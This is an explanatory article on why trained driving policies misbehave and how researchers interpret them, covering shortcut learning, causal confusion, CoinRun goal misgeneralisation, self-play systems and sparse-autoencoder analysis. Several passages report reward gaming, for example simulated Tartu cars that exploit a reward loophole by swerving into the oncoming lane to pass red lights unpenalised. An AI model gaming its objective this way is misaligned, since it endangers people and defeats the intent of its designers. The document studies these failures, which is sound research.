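Suppose that in training, every red light comes with a stopped car just ahead, and every green light with a clear road. One policy learns to react to the light and another to the car:

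| Situation | In training? | Policy that reacts to the light | Policy that reacts to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, stopped car ahead | Yes | Stops | Stops |
| Green light, clear road | Yes | Drives on | Drives on |
| Red light, clear road | No | Stops | Runs the light |
| Green light, stopped car ahead | No | Hits the car | Stops |

Both policies get the maximum score in training. Raising the penalty for running a red light from 1 point to a million would change neither score, because neither policy runs a red light during training. If a tester removes the stopped car and leaves the light red, the policies act differently, and the one that reacts to the car drives into the junction.

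The policy that reacts to the light is dangerous too, because it would hit a car that had broken down at a green light. A good driver stops for either a red light or a stopped car. A policy that stops only when both are present would also get a perfect score in training, but it would fail in both of the new situations, where only one is present.

If a policy chooses between two actions based on two yes-or-no facts, it can face four situations. If training covers only two of them, either action is possible in each of the other two, so four policies fit the training perfectly. With five facts there are 32 situations, and if training covers 20 of them, 2¹² = 4,096 policies fit. A camera image contains far more than five facts, so the number of policies that fit can be much larger.

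Training is more likely to produce some of these policies than others. A stopped car usually fills much more of the image than a traffic light does, so a network might well learn to react to the car first. After that, learning to react to the light would not improve its score. Developers who anticipate this particular mistake can prevent it by including some training examples of red lights with an empty lane ahead.

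### Four causes of the same mistake

When a trained car runs a red light, engineers may be dealing with any of four problems:

| Cause | What happened in training | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A loophole in the reward | The car found a way past the light that the reward doesn't penalise | A corrected reward |
| Imperfect optimisation | The reward penalised the car, but the car hadn't yet learned to avoid the penalty | More or better training |
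| A shortcut in the data | The network matched the recorded drivers by reacting to something other than the light | Data in which the two cues come apart |
| A goal that generalises wrongly | The reward was right, but the policy learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward | More varied training situations |

Engineers can begin to separate these causes by using the training reward to score the drive in which the car failed to wait at the light. If that drive scores at least as high as waiting would have, the reward has a loophole. If it scores lower and the car met many such junctions in training, the optimisation is the likely problem. If it scores lower but the car never met such a junction in training, a shortcut or a wrong goal is more likely.

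Shortcuts and wrong goals both come from a coincidence in training, and a single failure to brake could result from either. Researchers usually say a policy has a wrong goal when it remains capable but uses its abilities for the wrong end. A car that changed lanes and took a detour to stay behind another car would be a clearer example of a wrong goal than one that simply drove through a red light.

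### Causal confusion

Shortcuts are a particular problem in imitation learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical networks that learn from the same recordings of a human driver. One network's camera image includes the dashboard, where a lamp comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same image with the dashboard masked.

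A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the brake lamp on the dashboard predicts the driver's action very well. The network that can see the lamp learns to brake when it is on. This works on the recordings, but on the road the lamp comes on only after the car has started to brake, so the network never starts braking. The network with the masked dashboard has to learn what made the driver brake, such as a pedestrian, and it drives well.

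De Haan and colleagues support the argument with another team's results from a simulator based on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. That team trained two networks of the same design, one with a record of the car's recent path and one without:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
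| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the human drivers better but drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, and the other team was not testing for causal confusion, so something else about the extra input may have contributed. But de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests, where they added only the previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, the network that received the previous action had a lower error on unseen recordings but scored fewer points when it played.

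*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and argues that it is widespread in networks that receive past observations. An example with invented numbers shows why. If a driver changes what she is doing 12 times in a minute, and the recording has ten steps a second, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time, but it never moves off from a standstill.

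More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the lamp and braking occur together in all of them. De Haan and colleagues therefore let the policy act. They train one network to drive with any subset of its inputs hidden. Then they either run it with different subsets hidden to see which inputs are associated with better driving, or ask an expert what to do in situations where hiding different subsets leads to different actions. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, but they don't have to try them all, because they fit a simple model of how much each input helps.

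According to the copycat paper, this method had worked only in simplified settings where the researchers had added the misleading input themselves. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a milder intervention in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, changing only the starting state of each demonstration. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm, which are much simpler tasks than driving.

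Modern driving benchmarks still allow such shortcuts. In the experiment by Löwens and colleagues, for example, the planner that drove from memory scored well on NAVSIM partly because the car was often already braking when a scene began.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts during training, so it can't rely for long on a cue that fails as soon as it takes control. But it can still learn the wrong goal if that goal and the intended one always coincide during training.

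The standard example is a video game called CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave an agent 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still ran skilfully to the end, often past the coin. The reward had no loophole, since only the coin earned points. But in training, moving right earned exactly as many points as seeking the coin, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

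*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that modest variety in the coin's position during training can be enough. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it appeared.

A robotaxi trained only with destinations on main roads might similarly learn to head for main roads. CoinRun shows that this can happen even when the reward is correct, but not how often it happens in driving. The researchers summarized the agent's behavior as "move right", but the agent may have been following something else that led to the right, such as the shape of the level.

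### Two self-play systems with similar rewards

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained Gigaflow's policy without any human driving data. One network of about six million weights controlled up to 150 road users in each simulated world and drove 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. Its reward has nine terms:

- reaching waypoints and the final goal,
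- collisions,
- leaving the road,
- uncomfortable acceleration,
- lane position and direction,
- forward speed,
- reversing,
- crossing a stop line on red,
- a small charge for each time step while the car is moving.

The trained policy beat the best earlier systems on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that these benchmarks define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights, rewards progress and penalises hard braking. A policy that runs red lights when nobody is crossing could therefore outscore a law-abiding one in nuPlan, so a high nuPlan score is not evidence that a car obeys traffic lights.

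A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia then tried to build a similar system with the aim of using it on the city's streets. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they report results for two networks: a Transformer, which can relate every object in the scene to every other, and a Deep Sets model, which compresses the objects into a short summary. These are the results on the test routes of CARLA's first leaderboard, with infractions given as rates:

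| | Gigaflow | Tartu Transformer | Tartu Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| Route completed | 97% | 84% | 56% |
| Red-light violations | 0.01 | 2.20 | 1.18 |
| Stop-sign violations | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Driving off the road | 0.64 | 0.72 | 3.28 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The two Tartu networks have almost the same driving score but drive differently. The Transformer gets much further along its routes and runs more red lights, while the Deep Sets model leaves the road more than four times as often. Both trained on the same map with the same reward and similar computing time, though the Deep Sets model runs faster and so collected about 11 times as much experience.

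Gigaflow and the Transformer differ even more strikingly at red lights. Both rewards penalise crossing a stop line on red, and the Tartu team believes the two systems model traffic lights in much the same way.

### How the Tartu cars ran red lights

The Tartu team watched recordings of 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations and estimated that in about 84% of them, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. The Tartu reward penalises a car only if it is on the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has passed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes. The team hypothesises that this difference caused most of the violations, which would mean the policy was meeting its training objective but failing under CARLA's definition.

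In the other 16%, or about 18 cases, the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove past the light and carried on. In the Tartu simulator, a stop line crosses only the lane that enters the junction, so a car on the other side of the road never touches it. This is a loophole in the reward, and the published weights show how it can pay. At the settings the team used for testing:

- crossing the line on red costs 1 point,
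- driving against the traffic costs about 0.025 points per step, or 0.25 points per second,
- waiting 10 seconds, the longest a light stays red in training, delays about two waypoints worth 0.25 points each.

If we ignore discounting and the risk of a crash, a detour with one second in the oncoming lane loses 0.25 points, a long wait loses up to 0.5 and driving straight through loses 1. The detour is therefore the best option under the reward as written, and a better learning algorithm would only find it more reliably. Knox and colleagues suggest watching for this kind of habit. The Tartu team proposes a further penalty for being in the junction while the light is red.

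But differing definitions can't easily explain why Gigaflow did so much better. If Gigaflow used the same definition in training, CARLA should have penalized it in the same way. Even if we remove 84% of the Transformer's violations on these routes, its rate is still about 0.35, compared with Gigaflow's 0.01.

The two systems differ in several other ways that might matter:

| | Gigaflow | Tartu Transformer |
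|---|---|---|
| Training maps | Altered versions of eight CARLA-style maps | The city of Tartu |
| Weights in the network | 6 million | 638,000 |
| Simulated experience | 9,500 years | 57 years |
| Traffic-light timing | Randomised around CARLA's usual timings | Each colour lasts 0.5 to 10 seconds at random |

Training on CARLA's own style of junction and signal timing may have helped Gigaflow to clear junctions before the light changed. The Tartu team found in early experiments that a larger network made little difference, but they did not test one as large as Gigaflow's with as much experience. The rewards may also differ in ways that the published descriptions leave unclear. Gigaflow's main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed list of reward terms in its appendix includes red lights but not stop signs. The comparison shows that similar-looking rewards can produce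 different driving, but not which difference between the systems was responsible.

### Stop signs that earned no reward

At stop signs, the Tartu policy had no instruction to follow. The city map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs, and since yield signs are far more common in Tartu, the team didn't penalise cars for crossing it. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

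| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| The car had nobody to give way to | 62% |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car didn't stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

The cars probably give way to avoid hitting each other, and the stop line has little or nothing to do with it, though someone who watched only the cases with cross traffic might conclude that the policy usually obeys stop signs. The researchers tested the policy in 63 scenarios on the Tartu map, in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although the stop line was in front of the other car. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scenario.

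Other human habits partly emerged. In 128 scenarios where the car started in the wrong lane for a turn, it moved to the correct lane in all but one, though it did so only 1 to 3 seconds before left turns. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it drove behind her in 71% of cases, stopped in 14% and cut in front of her in 15%. The reward has no term for frightening a pedestrian, so driving close behind her without hitting her scores at least as well as stopping.

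### Conventions that only the copies share

When two cars meet on a narrow road, they can pass safely if both move to their right or both move to their left. A reward for arriving without a crash is the same either way, so copies of one policy may learn either habit. If they learn to keep left, they will score perfectly with each other but crash into human drivers who keep right.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such habits "alien". They note that a car rewarded for reaching a destination safely might even learn to drive there backwards or on the wrong side of the road. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler case in *SPACER*. Many self-play simulators reward a car for reaching its goal and then remove it from the road, which encourages cars to speed up unnaturally as they approach. This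 is related to Distelzweig and colleagues' finding that policies overfit to the opponents they train against.

One remedy is to add reward terms until the odd habits disappear, as Gigaflow's designers did. Cornelisse and colleagues keep a very simple reward, with 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and add a small amount of human driving. They first train a network to imitate the recordings. Then they train a second network by self-play and penalise it for departing from the imitator. For each situation, the penalty is proportional to

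Σ τ(a) ln[τ(a)/π(a)]

where τ(a) is the probability that the imitator takes action a, π(a) is the probability that the self-play policy does, and the sum runs over all actions. If the imitator passes on the right 90% of the time and the policy does so 10% of the time, the sum is about 1.76. If the policy does so 80% of the time, it is about 0.04. The penalty therefore mostly affects choices where people have a clear habit and the policy goes against it.

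They tested the policies among replayed human drivers. The score is the share of drives in which the car reaches its goal without hitting anything or leaving the road:

| Human data | Score | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 0.941 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.968 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.973 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.976 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

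Adding 30 minutes of human data barely changes the score, but the policy then causes a third as many collisions and leaves the road about twice as often. A developer who looked only at the score would miss both changes. The imitation model used for comparison caused collisions in 1.6% of drives, even after learning from 52 days of recordings.

The replayed drivers can't react, so the test shows that the policy fits in better with what people had already done, but not how they would respond to the car. Chang and colleagues compare driving styles more directly, by measuring how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. They anchor self-play to a larger model of human driving, which raises the realism score from 0.710 to 0.741. The reward for reaching the goal is then unnecessary, because the human model already makes cars drive somewhere sensible.

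Self-play may make a car drive better without raising its benchmark score much. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, compares training one car at a time with self-play, in which the policy also controls some of the surrounding cars. The two versions score similarly on nuPlan, but Xiaomi uses the self-play version on real roads because it expects that version to handle other drivers more naturally. It attributes the similar scores to nuPlan's traffic, which follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and doesn't reward natural interaction. That is plausible, but the scores would also be similar if self-play didn't help much.

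### Explaining a driver by its reward

Objectives can still help explain behaviour. We usually explain what other drivers do by what they want, and this works well. If a car edges towards the middle of the road behind a lorry, we guess that the driver wants to overtake, and we expect her to wait if something is coming the other way.

Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, turn this into a method. They treat each driver as what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called an intentional system, one that acts as if to maximise some kind of reward. To explain why driver A slowed down when driver C overtook her, the method goes through these steps:

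1. It simulates the actions A could have taken and records the outcome of each, such as her final speed and her distance from the car in front.
2. It gives each outcome a value, which is higher the closer the outcome is to what A really did.
3. It finds the weights on speed, distance, lane changes and collisions that best reproduce those values. These weights are A's "reward profile" at that moment.
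4. It simulates the scene again without C's overtaking and uses the weights to choose A's best action.
5. If that action differs enough from the one it chooses with the overtaking, the method concludes that C's overtaking caused A's action.

The weights then supply the reason, for instance that A slowed down because she gave priority to safety.

Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes from German motorways, each with two cars driving close together in one lane. To decide which links were real, they assumed that these two cars influenced each other and that all other pairs were independent. The F₁ score combines the share of real links the method found with the share of its links that were real. At its best setting, the method scored 0.768 out of 1. It was far more precise than their earlier reward-based method, but another of their earlier methods, which didn't use a reward,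 had a higher F₁ score.

Rewards can predict how trained policies drive, as well as how people drive. Gigaflow's policy receives its red-light weight as an input, and lowering that weight makes the policy more likely to run red lights, with no retraining. In the Tartu simulator, each car gets a random collision weight between 0 and 1. About 19% of pairs of cars include a car with a weight below 0.1, but these pairs account for 49% of collisions.

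This kind of explanation works best when the driver is competent, the new situation resembles those in which the driver learned, and the list of possible motives includes the ones that matter. It is enough for many purposes. For example, a cyclist deciding whether to pull out needs to know that the approaching car will avoid hitting her, not how its network works. But the explanation fails for the policy in the red-light example that reacts to the car. Its reward penalised running red lights, and it stopped at every one in training, but anyone who inferred that it wanted to obey the law would wrongly expect it to stop at a red light when the junction is empty.

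### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Observers can't avoid this problem by inferring the reward from the driving, because a reward for stopping at red lights and a reward for stopping behind stationary cars fit that policy's training drives equally well.

The same is true of the weights within a reward. Suppose a driver treats a crash as being as bad as C seconds of delay. Slowing down past a parked van costs her 3 seconds and removes a 1-in-100,000 chance of a crash, so she slows down if

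C/100,000 > 3, or C > 300,000

Watching her slow down shows only that C is above 300,000. Drivers with C = 1,000,000 and C = 10,000,000 would both slow down here. If slowing down somewhere else added 30 seconds for the same reduction in risk, the driver with C = 1,000,000 would keep going, because the reduction is worth only 10 seconds to her, while the driver with C = 10,000,000 would slow down, because it is worth 100 seconds to her.

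The Tartu team observed something similar in their simulator. Cars with a very low penalty weight for leaving the road left it more often, but all cars with a weight above 0.25 avoided the edge about equally well. An observer couldn't tell from this behaviour whether a car's weight was 0.3 or 1.

Some rewards can't be told apart in any situation. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding a shaping bonus that depends only on where the car starts. A reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it technically fits any driver.

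Howard and colleagues get a single set of weights from a single decision only because they decide in advance how quickly an action's value falls as its outcome gets further from what the driver did. They acknowledge that if their list of motives omits the real one, the method may give the weight to another motive that happens to occur alongside it. In one scene, where a road divided, the method correctly found that two cars had influenced each other, but the actions it simulated to reach that conclusion included a car veering off the road. The list of motives included nothing about staying in a lane.

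## Reading the internal features of a driving network

A policy that stops for red lights and one that stops for the car in front may drive identically in every test, but they calculate different things from the camera image. Developers can record the numbers a network calculates between the image and the planned path, and can change one to see whether the path changes. These numbers are hard to interpret because a driving network produces thousands of them for each image and training doesn't label them.

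### Heat maps of the camera image

Many explanations of driving networks are heat maps laid over the camera image. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced the output most. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. An attention map shows weights that the network already calculates when it runs. A Transformer combines information from different parts of the image in a weighted average, and the map highlights the parts with the largest weights.

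A large attention weight doesn't always mean a large influence. Suppose a network gives a patch of sky a weight of 0.8 and a traffic light a weight of 0.2, then multiplies those weights by values of 0.1 and 2. The sky contributes 0.08 to the result and the light contributes 0.4. An attention map would show the sky four times as brightly as the light, although the light contributes five times as much.

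The evidence from driving is mixed. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) cites an early study in which attention maps often highlighted regions with no objects. It also cites two studies in which attention was a good guide to which objects mattered for safety, but both tested PlanT, a planner whose attention weights apply to whole objects. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) warns that in planners with several components, attention may be only weakly related to the visual evidence the plan is based on.

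Saliency maps can fail the more basic test of whether they depend on what the network learned. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites experiments in which many maps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights.

In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) compared saliency maps with the actual positions of objects. They took TCP, a network that drives in CARLA with one front camera, and added a training term that encourages it to respond to more varied parts of the image. In one CARLA town, the new network's maps covered 30% of the area of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, compared with 9% for the original. But for both networks, only 2% of the highlighted area fell on such an object. They say this is because the objects fill little of the image and the network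 also uses other parts of the scene.

The new network raised the driving score from 53 to 62. The extra training term could have changed both the maps and the driving, so this improvement doesn't show that better maps led to better driving. The total amount of highlighting was only weakly correlated with the new network's two steering outputs (0.12 and 0.19), explaining 1.5% and 3.5% of their variance. For the first output, the paper claims that the new network's highlighting explains three times as much variance as the original's, but its correlations give the opposite result.

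Even an accurate heat map shows only where in the image the network found something useful. If it highlights a traffic light, the network may be responding to the light's colour, or only treating the light as a sign of a junction. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, add that a heat map can't easily show a response to weather or lighting, which affect the whole image, or to the car's speed, which isn't in the image.

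### Copying the network with a simpler policy

Another approach is to train a simpler policy, called a surrogate, to imitate the network and then read the surrogate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that use surrogate policies, 17 of which use decision trees. A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the light red?" and "Is the gap under 20 metres?"

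The tree explains the network only if the two behave alike. A common measure is fidelity, the share of situations in which they choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) writes it as

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[T(x) = π(x)]

where the sum runs over N situations x that the researchers did not use to train the tree, T(x) is the tree's action, π(x) is the network's, and the bracket counts 1 when they match and 0 otherwise.

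High fidelity doesn't guarantee the right explanation. Suppose a tree that checks only whether the light is red is used to copy the earlier policy, which stops for the car in front. If the test contains only the two situations from training, fidelity is 100%. If 10 of 1,000 test situations are red lights at an empty junction, fidelity is 99%, and those 10 are the only evidence that the tree's explanation is wrong.

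Matching the network's score is even weaker evidence. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) copied a network that balances a pole on a moving cart into a surrogate decision tree. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes, but it rapidly switched the direction of its push, while the network pushed smoothly. *ORCAID* (2026) therefore reports both the reward each surrogate earns and how far its actions are from the original network's.

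Policies seem harder to imitate when they use camera input. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model to imitate a policy and predict how the scene will develop. The model accounted for 82% of the variance in a parking policy's actions, but only 64% for a driving policy that uses camera images. *DreamTest* uses the model only to choose which tests to run in the full simulator, so the model needs to rank risky situations correctly but doesn't need to match every action.

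A faithful tree may also be too big to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trees up to 15 questions deep contain about 1,800 questions each. The questions also don't help if nobody knows what they refer to. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) made trees for Atari games from 16 quantities that a neural network had extracted from the screen. The first question in one tree for *Ms. Pac-Man* is whether quantity 12 is at most 14,173.283, so a reader can follow every step to the chosen action without learning whether a ghost affected it.

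Decision trees work better when their inputs already have names. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated motorway car with a safety shield, software that blocks dangerous actions. Small trees show that the shield forbids changing lanes when another car is alongside. These trees explain which actions the shield allows, but not why the policy chose a particular one.

### Sparse autoencoders step by step

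Researchers start examining the network itself with its activations, the numbers it calculates for a given scene. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network has more things to represent than it has activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate these things by describing each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary.

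1. Researchers run the driving network on many scenes and record the activations x at one point in it.
2. They train the SAE to rebuild each x using only a few features at a time.
3. For each feature, they look at the scenes in which it is most active and give it a name, such as "car ahead".
4. They raise or lower that feature, leave the others alone, and convert the result back into activations.
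5. They pass the changed activations through the rest of the driving network and measure how the planned path changes.

In step 2, the SAE calculates

z = ReLU(TopK(Ex, k)) and x̂ = Dz

where z lists how active each feature is and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the matrices E and D. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, meaning the pattern of activations that it adds when active. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, train their SAEs with a loss that is essentially

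L = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² + A/32

The first term is the share of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second, A, trains features that have stopped activating to rebuild that missing part, so that they don't stay unused.

As a small invented example, suppose the activation is (4, 3), the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only one may be active. Multiplying the activation by each direction gives 4, 3 and 4.8, so the SAE keeps the third feature. The rebuilt activation is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), and the first term of the loss is

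(1.12² + 0.84²) / (4² + 3²) = 1.96/25 ≈ 0.08

Suppose the rest of the network brakes at half the second number, in m/s². With the rebuilt activation, it brakes at 1.92 m/s². If researchers raise the third feature from 4.8 to 6.8, the second number becomes 5.44 and the braking rises to 2.72 m/s², so the change adds 0.80 m/s². The original activation produces braking of 1.5 m/s². Anyone who compared 2.72 with 1.5 would attribute 1.22 m/s² to the change, although 0.42 of that comes from the SAE's error in rebuilding the activation.

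### A planner with one camera

Gagvani and colleagues applied these steps to a small planner they built. The planner receives one front-camera image, the last four seconds of the car's motion, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). The query, a list of 384 numbers, initially contains only the motion and the instruction. Four Transformer blocks then add information from the image. The planner uses the final query to produce 50 possible paths for the next five seconds and to predict how far each will be from the human driver's path. It picks the path with the lowest predicted error.

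They trained the planner on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset that concentrates on rare situations. In open-loop tests, its path was 1.40 m from the human driver's on average, slightly closer than the paths of the three similar planners they compared it with. They then trained an SAE on the query after each block, using about 416,000 recorded activations. Each SAE has 384 features, of which at most 24 can be active at once.

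Gagvani and colleagues use a small dictionary, with exactly as many features as the activation has numbers. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of language models, describes the usual design as having far more features than numbers, and cautions that even then the features may not be a complete list. The smaller dictionary leaves less room to separate concepts that share the same numbers.

### Recovering an input

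Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes. They found four groups, which correspond to driving straight slowly, driving straight fast, turning left and turning right. The most active group in a scene predicts the route instruction correctly 98.3% of the time, although the grouping method never used the instructions.

This is weak evidence that the SAE revealed anything new, because the route instruction and the car's speed are planner inputs that go directly into the query the SAE describes. The result is still a useful check on the SAE, since it shows that the features preserve this information in an orderly form.

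The overall accuracy of 98.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because most scenes involve driving straight. Accuracy is 99.8% for straight scenes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures imply that between about 78% and 89% of scenes are straight, so always guessing "straight" would be right that often.

Rare hazards are likely to be missing from these groups. Before forming them, Gagvani and colleagues removed 125 features that were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, because such features give unreliable correlations. This is statistically reasonable, but it would probably remove a feature for a police officer's hand signal.

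### How much comes from the image?

Gagvani and colleagues next measured how much each input affects the features. They took 9,000 images and ran the planner on each with all three route instructions and two versions of the car's recent motion, one stationary and one moving at about 6 m/s. They then divided the variance in the features between the inputs:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
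| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Recent motion | 24.0% |
| Instruction and motion together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and instruction together | 7.2% |
| Image and motion together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The image accounts for 14.3% of the variance directly and another 18.5% through interactions, in which its effect depends on the other inputs. For example, an empty side road on the left might matter only when the instruction is to turn left. The planner therefore doesn't simply copy its motion and instructions, as one using the own-motion shortcut might, but two thirds of the variance doesn't involve the image.

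These shares of the variance don't measure importance for safety. A feature that responds only to pedestrians might be active in one scene in a hundred and contribute almost nothing to the variance, yet determine whether the car brakes. The shares also depend on the mix of inputs. The experiment paired each image with all three instructions equally often, whereas most real scenes involve driving straight, so the instruction probably accounts for a larger share here than it would in normal driving.

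### Turning a green light red

A more direct test is to change one thing in the image and leave the other inputs unchanged. Gagvani and colleagues used an object detector to list what was in each scene, a vision-language model to propose a suitable change, and an image editor to make it. From 1,000 scenes they obtained 615 edited images. The edits turned a green light red in 193 images, added a pedestrian in 145, and added a stop sign in 46.

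In one example, changing the traffic light from green to red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop. The motion and the instruction stayed the same, so the edit must have caused the change. This is good evidence that the planner responds to the light in that scene and not only to other traffic. Gagvani and colleagues don't report how often a red light made the planner stop, so it isn't clear how typical the example is.

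The editor sometimes changed more than it should have. In one failed edit, it added a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars, so a change in the plan could be due to the missing cars. In another case the edit was clear, but the new stop sign shortened the path only slightly.

### Does changing the feature change the braking?

An image edit shows that a feature responds to a red light, but not that the feature makes the car brake, because the red light might affect the plan through other features. Gagvani and colleagues therefore raised one feature at a time, without editing the image, and measured the new path. Raising feature 137 had the clearest effect on braking, which increased in all 64 scenes where they tested it.

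Feature 137 belongs to the group associated with driving straight at high speed. Someone who named it from the scenes that activate it might have called it "open road" and expected it to make the car keep going. Researchers therefore need to check a feature's name against what happens when they change the feature.

Gagvani and colleagues then checked whether features that respond to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian also make the car brake when their activation is raised directly. The two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3% of the variance in the other. A correlation this low is of little use for predicting what an individual feature will do, although the paper calls the agreement moderate.

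Correlations from ordinary driving can also mislead. Across 270 features, raising those that were more active in scenes with heavy braking tended to increase braking. For path curvature, the relationship was reversed. The direct effect matched the correlation in only 40% of cases, so an engineer who relied on the correlation when choosing a feature to make the car turn more sharply would usually have chosen wrongly.

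### What the 3.44% improvement shows

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve the planner. They trained a small extra network, an adapter, to correct the predicted error of each of the 50 paths. It doesn't create new paths, but it can change which one the planner picks. To find out whether the SAE was responsible for the improvement, they trained two other adapters:

| Information given to the adapter | Fall in error of the chosen path |
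|---|---|
| The original activations | 2.74% |
| Output of an untrained encoder, trained with the adapter | 2.86% |
| SAE features | 3.44% |

A 3.44% reduction in an average error of 1.40 m is about 5 cm. The adapter with the original activations achieves four fifths of that reduction, so about 1 cm depends on the SAE. Gagvani and colleagues report one result per adapter, without repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell whether a difference this small is due to chance.

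The result suggests that the features give the adapter information in a convenient form. It doesn't test whether people have named the features correctly, because the adapter would work just as well without the names.

### Linking features to separate scores

Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS, an existing planner, on the NAVSIM benchmark. GTRS rates many possible paths. Separate parts of the network, called heads, predict how each path will do on components of the benchmark score, such as collisions, traffic lights and progress. Researchers can therefore look for the features that affect the predicted traffic-light score, which would be harder if the planner predicted only a total.

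They placed an SAE just before these heads and linked features to scores in three steps. First, they used gradients to estimate quickly how much each feature affected each head. They then tested the most promising features one at a time by replacing the feature's value with its average and recording the change in the predicted score:

influence = average of |f(z) − f(z with feature i at its average)|

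where f is the head's output. Finally, they kept only links above a chosen fraction of the strongest influence on that head.

How strongly a feature responds to a scene is separate from how it affects the choice of path. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight on.

Several features respond to a car ahead. As one would expect, they affect the predicted collision and progress scores, and their effect on the collision scores is much stronger for paths that would hit the car. But they also affect the predicted traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard think the network learned to associate a nearby car with traffic lights because cars often stop close together at junctions.

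This is the same kind of shortcut as in the earlier example, where the policy stops for the car in front. GTRS may still use the lights, though, because other features may respond to them. The benchmark can't show whether it does, since GTRS with the SAE already scores 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights.

Motzkus and Bernhard found a simpler problem in another planner, iPad, by removing its inputs one at a time. Removing the rear camera changed none of the features, and they found no measurable gradient from the plan to that camera. They say this is because the training data didn't require the planner to use it.

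### Suppressing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then looked for features that made GTRS drive worse. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads. Features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and also affected several heads. They set all three to zero in every scene and scored the resulting paths:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
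| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

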